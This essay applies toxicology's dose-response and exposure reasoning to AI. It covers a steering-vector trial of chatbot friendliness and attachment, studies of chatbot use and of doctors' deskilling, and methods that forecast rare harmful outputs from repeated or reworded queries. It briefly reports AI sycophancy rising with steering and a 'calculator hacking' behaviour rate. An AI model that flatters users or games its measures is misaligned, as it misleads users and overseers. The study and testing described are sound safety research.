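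The rat study can't show which assumption is right. A curve that stays at zero up to 5 mg per kg and then rises predicts about 2, 8 and 24 damaged livers in the three groups, almost exactly what the laboratory found. Testing the permitted dose directly would be impractical, because showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million animals without a single case.

EPA has moved away from choosing its method for estimating low-dose risk by disease. Its assessors now ask how the substance causes harm, and whether that mechanism suggests a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses. If they have enough data, they model the curve below the tested doses. Otherwise they default to a straight line, a threshold-style limit with uncertainty factors, or both, depending on their conclusions about the mechanism.

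Radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. Much of the human evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, whose cancer rates rise with dose, but the extra cases at the lowest doses are too few to establish the shape of the curve. In 2005 the French academies of sciences and medicine argued that the model overstates the risk because cells repair slight damage well. A few months later, a committee of the US National Research Council kept the model after studying the question for several years. If the model overstates the risk, governments may spend money or evacuate people for little benefit, and if it understates the risk, more people get cancer than the rules allow for.

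### Curves that change direction

Both too little and too much of a vitamin or mineral can do harm. Some researchers claim a similar pattern, called hormesis, for many poisons and for radiation. They think small doses do good by stimulating the body's defences. If they are right, limits that assume harm is proportional to dose are too strict.

Other researchers worry about the opposite error. A chemical that imitates a hormone might have an effect at a low dose that disappears at a higher one, for instance because the body becomes less sensitive to the hormone when there is a lot of it. A laboratory that tested only 10, 30 and 100 mg could miss an effect that peaks at 0.1 mg, and the calculated limit would permit that dose.

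Sceptics reply that an apparent reversal is often due to chance. If the true rates of harm at two doses are 6% and 10%, and each group has 50 animals, the lower-dose group will have more cases in about one study in six. In studies of people, a reversal can also come from differences between the groups other than dose. Moderate drinkers sometimes appear healthier than people who don't drink, but some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were ill.

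The standard calculations can't represent a response that changes direction as the dose increases. EPA's method assumes that a higher dose does not ordinarily reduce the response, and every curve that More and colleagues (2022) use either always rises or always falls. If none of the curves fits, they advise assessors to check whether the data change direction. This check works only if the study included doses both below and above the point where the response changes direction.

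### Why a gradient suggests a cause

Dose-response data can also help show that a substance causes harm. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. The fifth is a "biological gradient", meaning that the disease becomes more common as exposure increases.

Hill's example is smoking among doctors. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. If something other than smoking were responsible, it would have to be more common among smokers and increase with the number of cigarettes they smoked. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to smoking should be easy to find. If light smokers had died of lung cancer more often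 than heavy smokers, the case against smoking would have been weaker, because the pattern would have needed a more complicated explanation.

Harm can rise with dose even when the dose does not cause it. Heavy smokers also tend to drink more, so deaths from liver disease could rise with the number of cigarettes smoked even if tobacco did nothing to the liver. Animal experiments largely avoid this problem when the laboratory assigns doses at random.

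The lack of a gradient doesn't rule out a cause either, because heavier exposure adds nothing if the lightest exposure in a study already produces the full effect. Hill considered none of his nine points indispensable. Doll (2002), who worked with him on smoking, made one exception: the disease must follow the exposure after a suitable interval.

### What the method presupposes

All these calculations need a dose that can be measured on a meaningful scale. In a feeding study, 20 mg is twice as much as 10 mg, and every laboratory can check the amount. Dose is often harder to measure outside the laboratory. Hill noted that investigators of a dusty workplace may struggle to measure the dust satisfactorily. Random errors in estimating each worker's exposure usually make the dose-response curve look flatter than it is, so a real effect can appear weak or disappear.

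The limit also covers only the effects that researchers examined. The invented rat study measured only liver effects, so it provides no evidence about memory or fertility. EPA advises assessors to model every relevant effect in a study, because the effect with the lowest NOAEL may not have the lowest BMDL.

The agent must also stay the same. A pure compound has the same properties in the laboratory and in next year's food, but a supplier can change a language model between testing and use. Even in toxicology, the composition of a mixture may be uncertain. If assessors can rule out the excluded categories but can't identify every ingredient, More and colleagues (2019) allow them to treat the unknown ingredients as possible causes of DNA damage and apply the strictest threshold to their total.

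Finally, the assessor needs good reason to think that results at high doses in animals apply to low doses in people. Uncertainty factors allow for people being more sensitive than rats, but they don't correct for a disease that the animals don't develop at all. Hill pointed out that arsenic undoubtedly caused skin cancer in people, although nobody had been able to produce that effect in any other animal. A study of skin cancer in those animals would have found no effect at any dose, and the assessor would have taken the highest dose tested as the NOAEL.

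## Dose-response experiments with AI systems

Researchers who want a dose-response curve for an AI system first have to choose what to measure as the dose, whereas a toxicologist can weigh it. Minutes of use and number of sessions are easy to count, but ten minutes of help with a tax form is a different exposure from ten minutes of comfort after a divorce. The strength of a behaviour, such as how warmly a chatbot talks, is closer to a toxicologist's dose, but researchers have to build a scale for it and check that people notice the difference between levels.

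Autonomy is harder to measure. Systems can be ranked from those that only make suggestions, to those that act after approval, to those that act alone, but nobody knows whether the two steps are equally large. A developer could instead count the actions a system takes between human checks, although a thousand web searches may matter less than one deleted file.

### Turning friendliness into a dose

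*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to control the strength of a behaviour. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a personal relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings, talking about itself and showing interest in the user's life. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with public weights, because their method requires access to the model's internal calculations.

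As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to change what the model writes:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. The researchers add the full vector at +1, subtract it at −1, and leave the model unchanged at 0.

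To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one reserved reply. Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the reserved ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They trained 32 such vectors and chose one that changed the behaviour strongly without making the text much less coherent.

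Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them during a conversation. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot halfway through to act more like a tool or more like a close friend. Models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. This test used λ at ±1.5, stronger than any dose in the main trials, so it is only indirect evidence that the weaker doses stayed constant.

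Kirk and colleagues calibrated the dose, λ, with 297 people, who rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The ratings rose linearly with λ, and coherence showed no clear trend. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, most of the model's scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal for λ between −1 and +1, so they kept to that range.

Higher doses of friendliness also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so the trials can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

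### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

In the larger of the two trials, 1,996 of the 2,028 British adults who signed up talked to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. They also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. For half the participants, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started stayed to the end. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey after a month without further conversations.

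The main analysis compares the two friendlier versions with the two more reserved ones:

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Friendlier versions compared with reserved ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
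| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions had fallen and ratings of the reserved ones had risen, so general boredom with the task can't fully explain the change. Developers often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when friendliness appeals most.

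Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by nearly two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster at higher doses, while people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people keep wanting something they like less than before.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than the difference between doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations and a paid task were both ending, so those endings may explain it. They don't explain the six-point difference between the friendlier and reserved versions, because both groups finished at the same time.

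Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning more money. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the longer exposure may not explain the difference. Within the four-week trial, goodbyes were common both at +0.5 and at −1, the coldest setting, and the friendlier and reserved groups did not clearly differ overall. At −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

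### The peak in the middle

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future were all highest when friendliness was set to +0.5, and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil from excessive emotion in a machine, much as they do from a robot that looks almost human. Sycophancy alone can't explain the attachment, because sycophancy kept rising between +0.5 and +1 while attachment fell.

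The location of the peak is uncertain because the trial had only three doses from 0 upwards, so the true maximum could lie some distance above or below +0.5. To place commercial models on the same scale, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39). They describe this as close to the dose with the greatest effect, but it is about halfway between 0 and +0.5. The match also relies on an AI's ratings of single replies, whereas the effects came from weeks of conversation.

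After four weeks, but not after a single session, people who had used friendlier versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. This belief rose steadily with the dose, whereas some other outcomes peaked in the middle.

### No measured benefit to health

Friendlier chatbots did not improve people's psychological health over the month. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, loneliness, contact with other people and general wellbeing. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, and for social health from −0.02 to +0.10, so the data rule out all but small average effects in either direction. The data don't show whether using either kind of chatbot is better or worse than using none, because everyone in the comparison used one.

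Conversations lifted people's mood. Straight after talking to a friendlier version, participants felt about 2.5 points more positive than those who talked to a reserved one, but the lift shrank over the month. People who talked about emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topics probably caused this difference, but the policy debates may have helped rather than the emotional conversations doing harm. A non-randomised comparison with the single-session trial supports this explanation.

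Because an average can hide a minority who do badly, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it rose or fell. In 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They calculated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a reserved one. The figure was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier version to people who discussed politics with a reserved one.

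The classification behind these figures uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise combined with a tiny fall counts as a sign of dependence. People with friendlier versions also liked them more at the start, which left more room for that liking to fall. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and no one has shown that it leads to one.

### Time spent with a chatbot

Another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is often relevant to claims about heavy use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

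People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this isn't a randomised dose effect. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for company. They would appear as a heavy user with a bad outcome even if the chatbot had no effect, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this.

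There were also few heavy users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. A trend fitted to these data is therefore weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening.

Even the results for voice and text are less clear than the random assignment suggests. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used the neutral or the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. But the assigned mode affected how much time people spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one. Typing for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual than talking for ten minutes, so adjusting for time means comparing different kinds of people.

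Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes, because they had no group without a chatbot. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they missed any earlier change.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a small one. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word games for comparison, any habit the companion's users had formed might have looked like a danger specific to AI.

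Later evidence is also mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, and other research in which lonely people who kept using one became more isolated. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This finding can't replace a trial that assigns participants different amounts of use, but it is a reason to run one.

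### Doctors' unaided skill

Exposure to an AI component can also change how people perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies performed with the AI off at four Polish centres.

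The centres introduced the AI in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies performed without AI (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

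The study has only two levels of exposure, none and some, so it gives no dose-response curve. It also compares two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme between them, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

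Detection with the AI switched on was also low, at 25.3%. This was below the earlier unaided rate, which is surprising because previous trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the previous trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already made doctors worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison.

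The speed of the fall is another reason for caution. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the period analysed they did 734 with AI, or about 39 each, plus some in a familiarisation period that the researchers excluded. Doctors this experienced seem unlikely to have forgotten how to see adenomas so quickly. A change in attention is a more plausible reason for losing a fifth of their detection rate, and it might reverse as quickly.

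Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection, and doesn't make clear how patients were selected. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, argue that when a tool reliably does one part of the job, doctors may redirect their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if clinics fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as generating a hypothesis and call for better trials.

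A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

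The Norwegian result doesn't directly contradict the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both findings could be right if the effect is temporary. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. A Japanese study, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

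### Can these results set a permitted exposure?

To set a limit as toxicologists do, a regulator would need a point of departure and a reason for each uncertainty factor. Kirk and colleagues come closest to supplying a point of departure, because they assigned the dose at random and tested five levels. If a regulator treated a λ of +0.5 as the lowest harmful dose and divided it by 10, the resulting limit of +0.05 would be almost the same as Llama's ordinary behaviour. λ is measured from the model's default, not from an absence of friendliness, so dividing it by 10 would not make the model a tenth as friendly. The same λ would also have a different effect in another model.

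The regulator would also have to decide what counts as harm. A six-point rise in sadness on a 100-point scale might reflect an unhealthy attachment or ordinary regret that something enjoyable is over. Neither trial shows at what level attachment begins to damage someone's life.

Attachment peaked at +0.5, so a rule that allowed doses up to that level would permit the version that produced the most attachment and forbid a friendlier one that produced less. Pushing chatbots past the peak would not be a sensible remedy, because sycophancy and belief in AI consciousness continue to rise. A lower cap could still reduce attachment, but its designers would have to say which of these effects it was meant to prevent.

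Both chatbot trials were short, and total exposure was small. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours with the chatbot over four weeks. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour a day passes that total in three days. The uncertainty factor for short studies is based on the assumption that longer exposure does harm at lower doses, but for chatbots it is unknown whether longer exposure would lower or raise the harmful dose. The chatbot's appeal fell over four weeks while users' sadness at parting from it rose, and either trend could stop or reverse in the second month.

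The people most likely to be harmed were also scarce or absent. Kirk and colleagues studied adults from the general population, under close supervision, although they cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. Every conversation had a button for reporting harm, but participants used it only for technical problems. Even if everyone who came to serious harm had pressed it, receiving no reports of harm from about 800 people with the friendlier versions would not rule out serious harm to one user in 270. Nobody has measured how much more strongly a lonely 14-year-old responds to a friendly chatbot than an average adult, so applying the usual safety factor of 10 for sensitive people would be a guess.

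Models change faster than researchers can test them. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 and published in December. A limit for a named model would soon be out of date, but a limit on a behaviour might last longer if researchers could score each new model with a standard test. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models, which is a first step, but researchers would still have to show that two models with the same score affect people in the same way.

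This evidence is still a good reason not to train chatbots for maximum friendliness by default, especially when users are likely to bring emotional problems to them. Friendlier versions increased attachment without being more helpful or improving users' measured health, so making a chatbot more reserved would apparently sacrifice little except appeal. This argument relies only on the randomised comparison between versions and doesn't require a precise limit.

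The case for limiting minutes is much weaker. A daily cap might protect some heavy users, but if loneliness causes heavy use, the cap would take a source of comfort from people who have few others. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more. But in their own results, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text at high levels of use. At the coldest setting in the other trial, many of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards. An abrupt change of manner could upset the people it was supposed to protect.

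For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of detection with and without it. This is sensible even if the Polish finding is wrong, because clinics need to know how their doctors perform when the system fails. The data can't show how much practice is enough. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to use AI on a quarter, half or three-quarters of their working days and then measure their unaided detection. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more if results differ widely between doctors.

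Researchers could also run a trial of daily time limits. They could randomly assign people to no chatbot use, up to 15 minutes a day or up to an hour a day, and compare the groups as assigned, even if some people exceeded their limits. Judging by the precision Kirk and colleagues achieved, roughly 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in emotional health. Such a trial could provide evidence for or against a time limit for the average adult, but it would be far too small to measure rare crises.

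## How exposure turns a small failure rate into harm

A trial with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly miss a crisis that strikes one user in a million each week. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would still cause hundreds of these crises every week, because

expected harms = number of uses × harm rate per use

Suppose a chatbot causes one serious harm per million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using it for one week. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it would cause 1,200 serious harms a week, or about 62,000 a year. If a regulator would tolerate only ten a week across the same number of users, the rate could be no higher than one in 120 million user-weeks. By the zero-failure rule, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 360 million user-weeks without a serious harm. A trial with 10,000 people would take about 690 years to accumulate that many.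 The released chatbot would do so in about two days, but its record would support the rate only if someone could find every serious harm.

The original rate might be acceptable to someone who uses the chatbot every week, whose yearly risk is about one in 19,000, but too high for a health ministry facing 62,000 cases. Some users can also be at much higher risk than the average. If all the harm falls on 1% of users, their yearly risk is about one in 190.

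The expected number of harmful answers is an average, and the number on a given day can be higher or lower. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully. The paper approximates the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day as 1. The actual chance is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, because some days will have two or three harmful answers and others none.

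### What a small test misses

If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a harmful response, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful responses is about one in 333. At a million queries a day, a rate that high would produce about 3,000 harmful responses daily.

Asking each test question only once hides even more, because most language models generate their answers partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers asked for 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

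Another model judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The rise is probably real, but its measured size depends on how accurate the judge was.

### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

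The chance that a query will produce a harmful answer is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries like those the model will receive, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.
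2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters after release. For 100,000 queries this is one in 100,000. Then convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale.

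Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one in a million (invented figures). A line through those two points gives this forecast:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed. But the forecast for 100,000 queries is that at least one would produce the behaviour about once in every 60 times it was asked.

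To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% were that close.

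The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, because the main tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

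The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

The first step requires many sampled answers when the probabilities are tiny. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make with a steering vector like the one in the friendliness trials. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the real model's rate, and it matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The technique requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't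 apply it to most commercial models.

### When users or queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and about a one in five chance for the riskiest rewording.

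Attackers also learn from each other. If the one-in-60 query in the table became popular and 60,000 people sent it, that query alone would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. A forecast that treats each query as an independent draw from the same distribution would not account for this.

Ordinary users seem to change less from one model to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and used the rates to forecast those after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

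The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked mattered much less. But the data left out business customers and software that calls the model directly. Overall, the forecasts were also about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had barely changed.

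Replaying conversations can't reveal the rarest failures either. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate smaller probabilities by splitting a rare event into more likely steps. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. However, a mathematical rule generates their prompts, and they warn that the results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

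### One fault in every copy

Unlike a thousand doctors, a thousand copies of one model all have the same blind spots. Suppose every new component design has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault (an invented figure). If 1,000 teams each design a component independently, about 100 of the components will be faulty. If one team makes 1,000 copies of its component, either all of them are faulty or none are. The expected number of faulty units is 100 in both cases, but with copies there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are faulty, which is almost impossible with independent designs.

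Clean records from a thousand cars that share a design are evidence about that one design, not a thousand separate confirmations that it is safe. The cars' miles do add up to a longer record for the design, provided the cars meet varied situations.

Shared faults also make one copy a poor check on another. If two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous answers, both will miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in 100 if they are copies that miss the same answers. Ariane 5's backup unit gave no protection because it shared the primary unit's fault.

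Because copies of a component share faults, a failure in the first few is a warning to the developer about all the others. It therefore makes sense to release a component gradually.

### Widening exposure in steps

Drug companies test a medicine on a limited number of people before selling it to many more. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) contains ICH E1, a guideline for Europe, Japan and the United States. It covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people should receive the drug in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year. Under the guideline, seeing no serious adverse reaction among those 100 gives reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%, which is the zero-failure rule again.

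These numbers are small partly because most adverse effects first appear within a few months. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterise effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 2,000, there is a 47% chance that nobody in a trial of 1,500 people will have it. If a million patients later take the drug, about 500 will.

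The guideline calls for more data if animal studies or similar drugs suggest delayed harm. More data may also be needed if the benefit is small, or if healthy people take the drug to prevent a disease that most of them would never get. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that offers a minor convenience to healthy people needs a larger test than one that helps with a serious illness.

Developers of driverless cars face a harder version of the problem. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify it.

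Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a partial way out. They calculate how likely the next stage of operation is to pass without a mishap, instead of trying to establish safety for the product's whole life. The assessor starts with a probability P that the design has no dangerous fault at all. Let x be the chance that a faulty design would have got through all past operation without a mishap, and let the next stage involve k times as much use as all past operation. After a clean record, the chance of a mishap-free next stage is

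(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The method uses whichever value of x gives the lowest answer. A very dangerous design would probably have failed already, and a nearly safe one will probably survive the next stage, so the worst case lies between them. These are some of the values that Bishop and colleagues calculate:

| Size of next stage compared with all past use | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
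|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The same | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Five times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor with 82% initial confidence could therefore let total use double at each stage, with at least a 95% chance that each stage would pass without a mishap. The risk of up to 5% applies to each stage separately, and over many stages the total risk can approach 18%, the assessor's initial doubt, because a faulty design will eventually fail.

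When a release is far larger than the test before it, the test record adds almost nothing to the developer's confidence that the first week will be safe. If 1,000 people try a chatbot for four weeks and the developer then releases it to 1.2 billion, the first week involves 300,000 times as much use as the whole test.

A clean record also justifies a shorter period of further use when the fleet is growing, because more cars are driving each month. If an assessor's confidence covers five times past use, two clean months justify another ten when the number of cars stays constant. When new cars join at a steady rate, one clean year justifies only about another year and a half.

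Staging mainly limits the harm done before anyone reacts. Suppose a fault causes one injury per 100,000 uses and the developer takes a week to notice the first injury and stop (these figures are also invented). At a million uses a day, the fault will injure about 70 more people during that week. At 10,000 uses a day, it will probably injure one more or none.

The calculation assumes that the component and its use don't change, and a single mishap invalidates the argument. The value of P must also be credible. Bishop and colleagues consider freedom from dangerous faults plausible for simple safety monitors in places like mines and factories, but not for cars on public roads. For a car's first road tests, they instead use confidence that the accident rate is very low. An assessor who is 80% sure of at most one accident per 100 million kilometres could run one test car for a month. If it had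 no accident, the assessor could run three cars the next month with about 90% confidence that none would have an accident. This works only while accidents at that rate would add negligible risk.

AI developers also restrict who can use a model's most dangerous functions. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access later.

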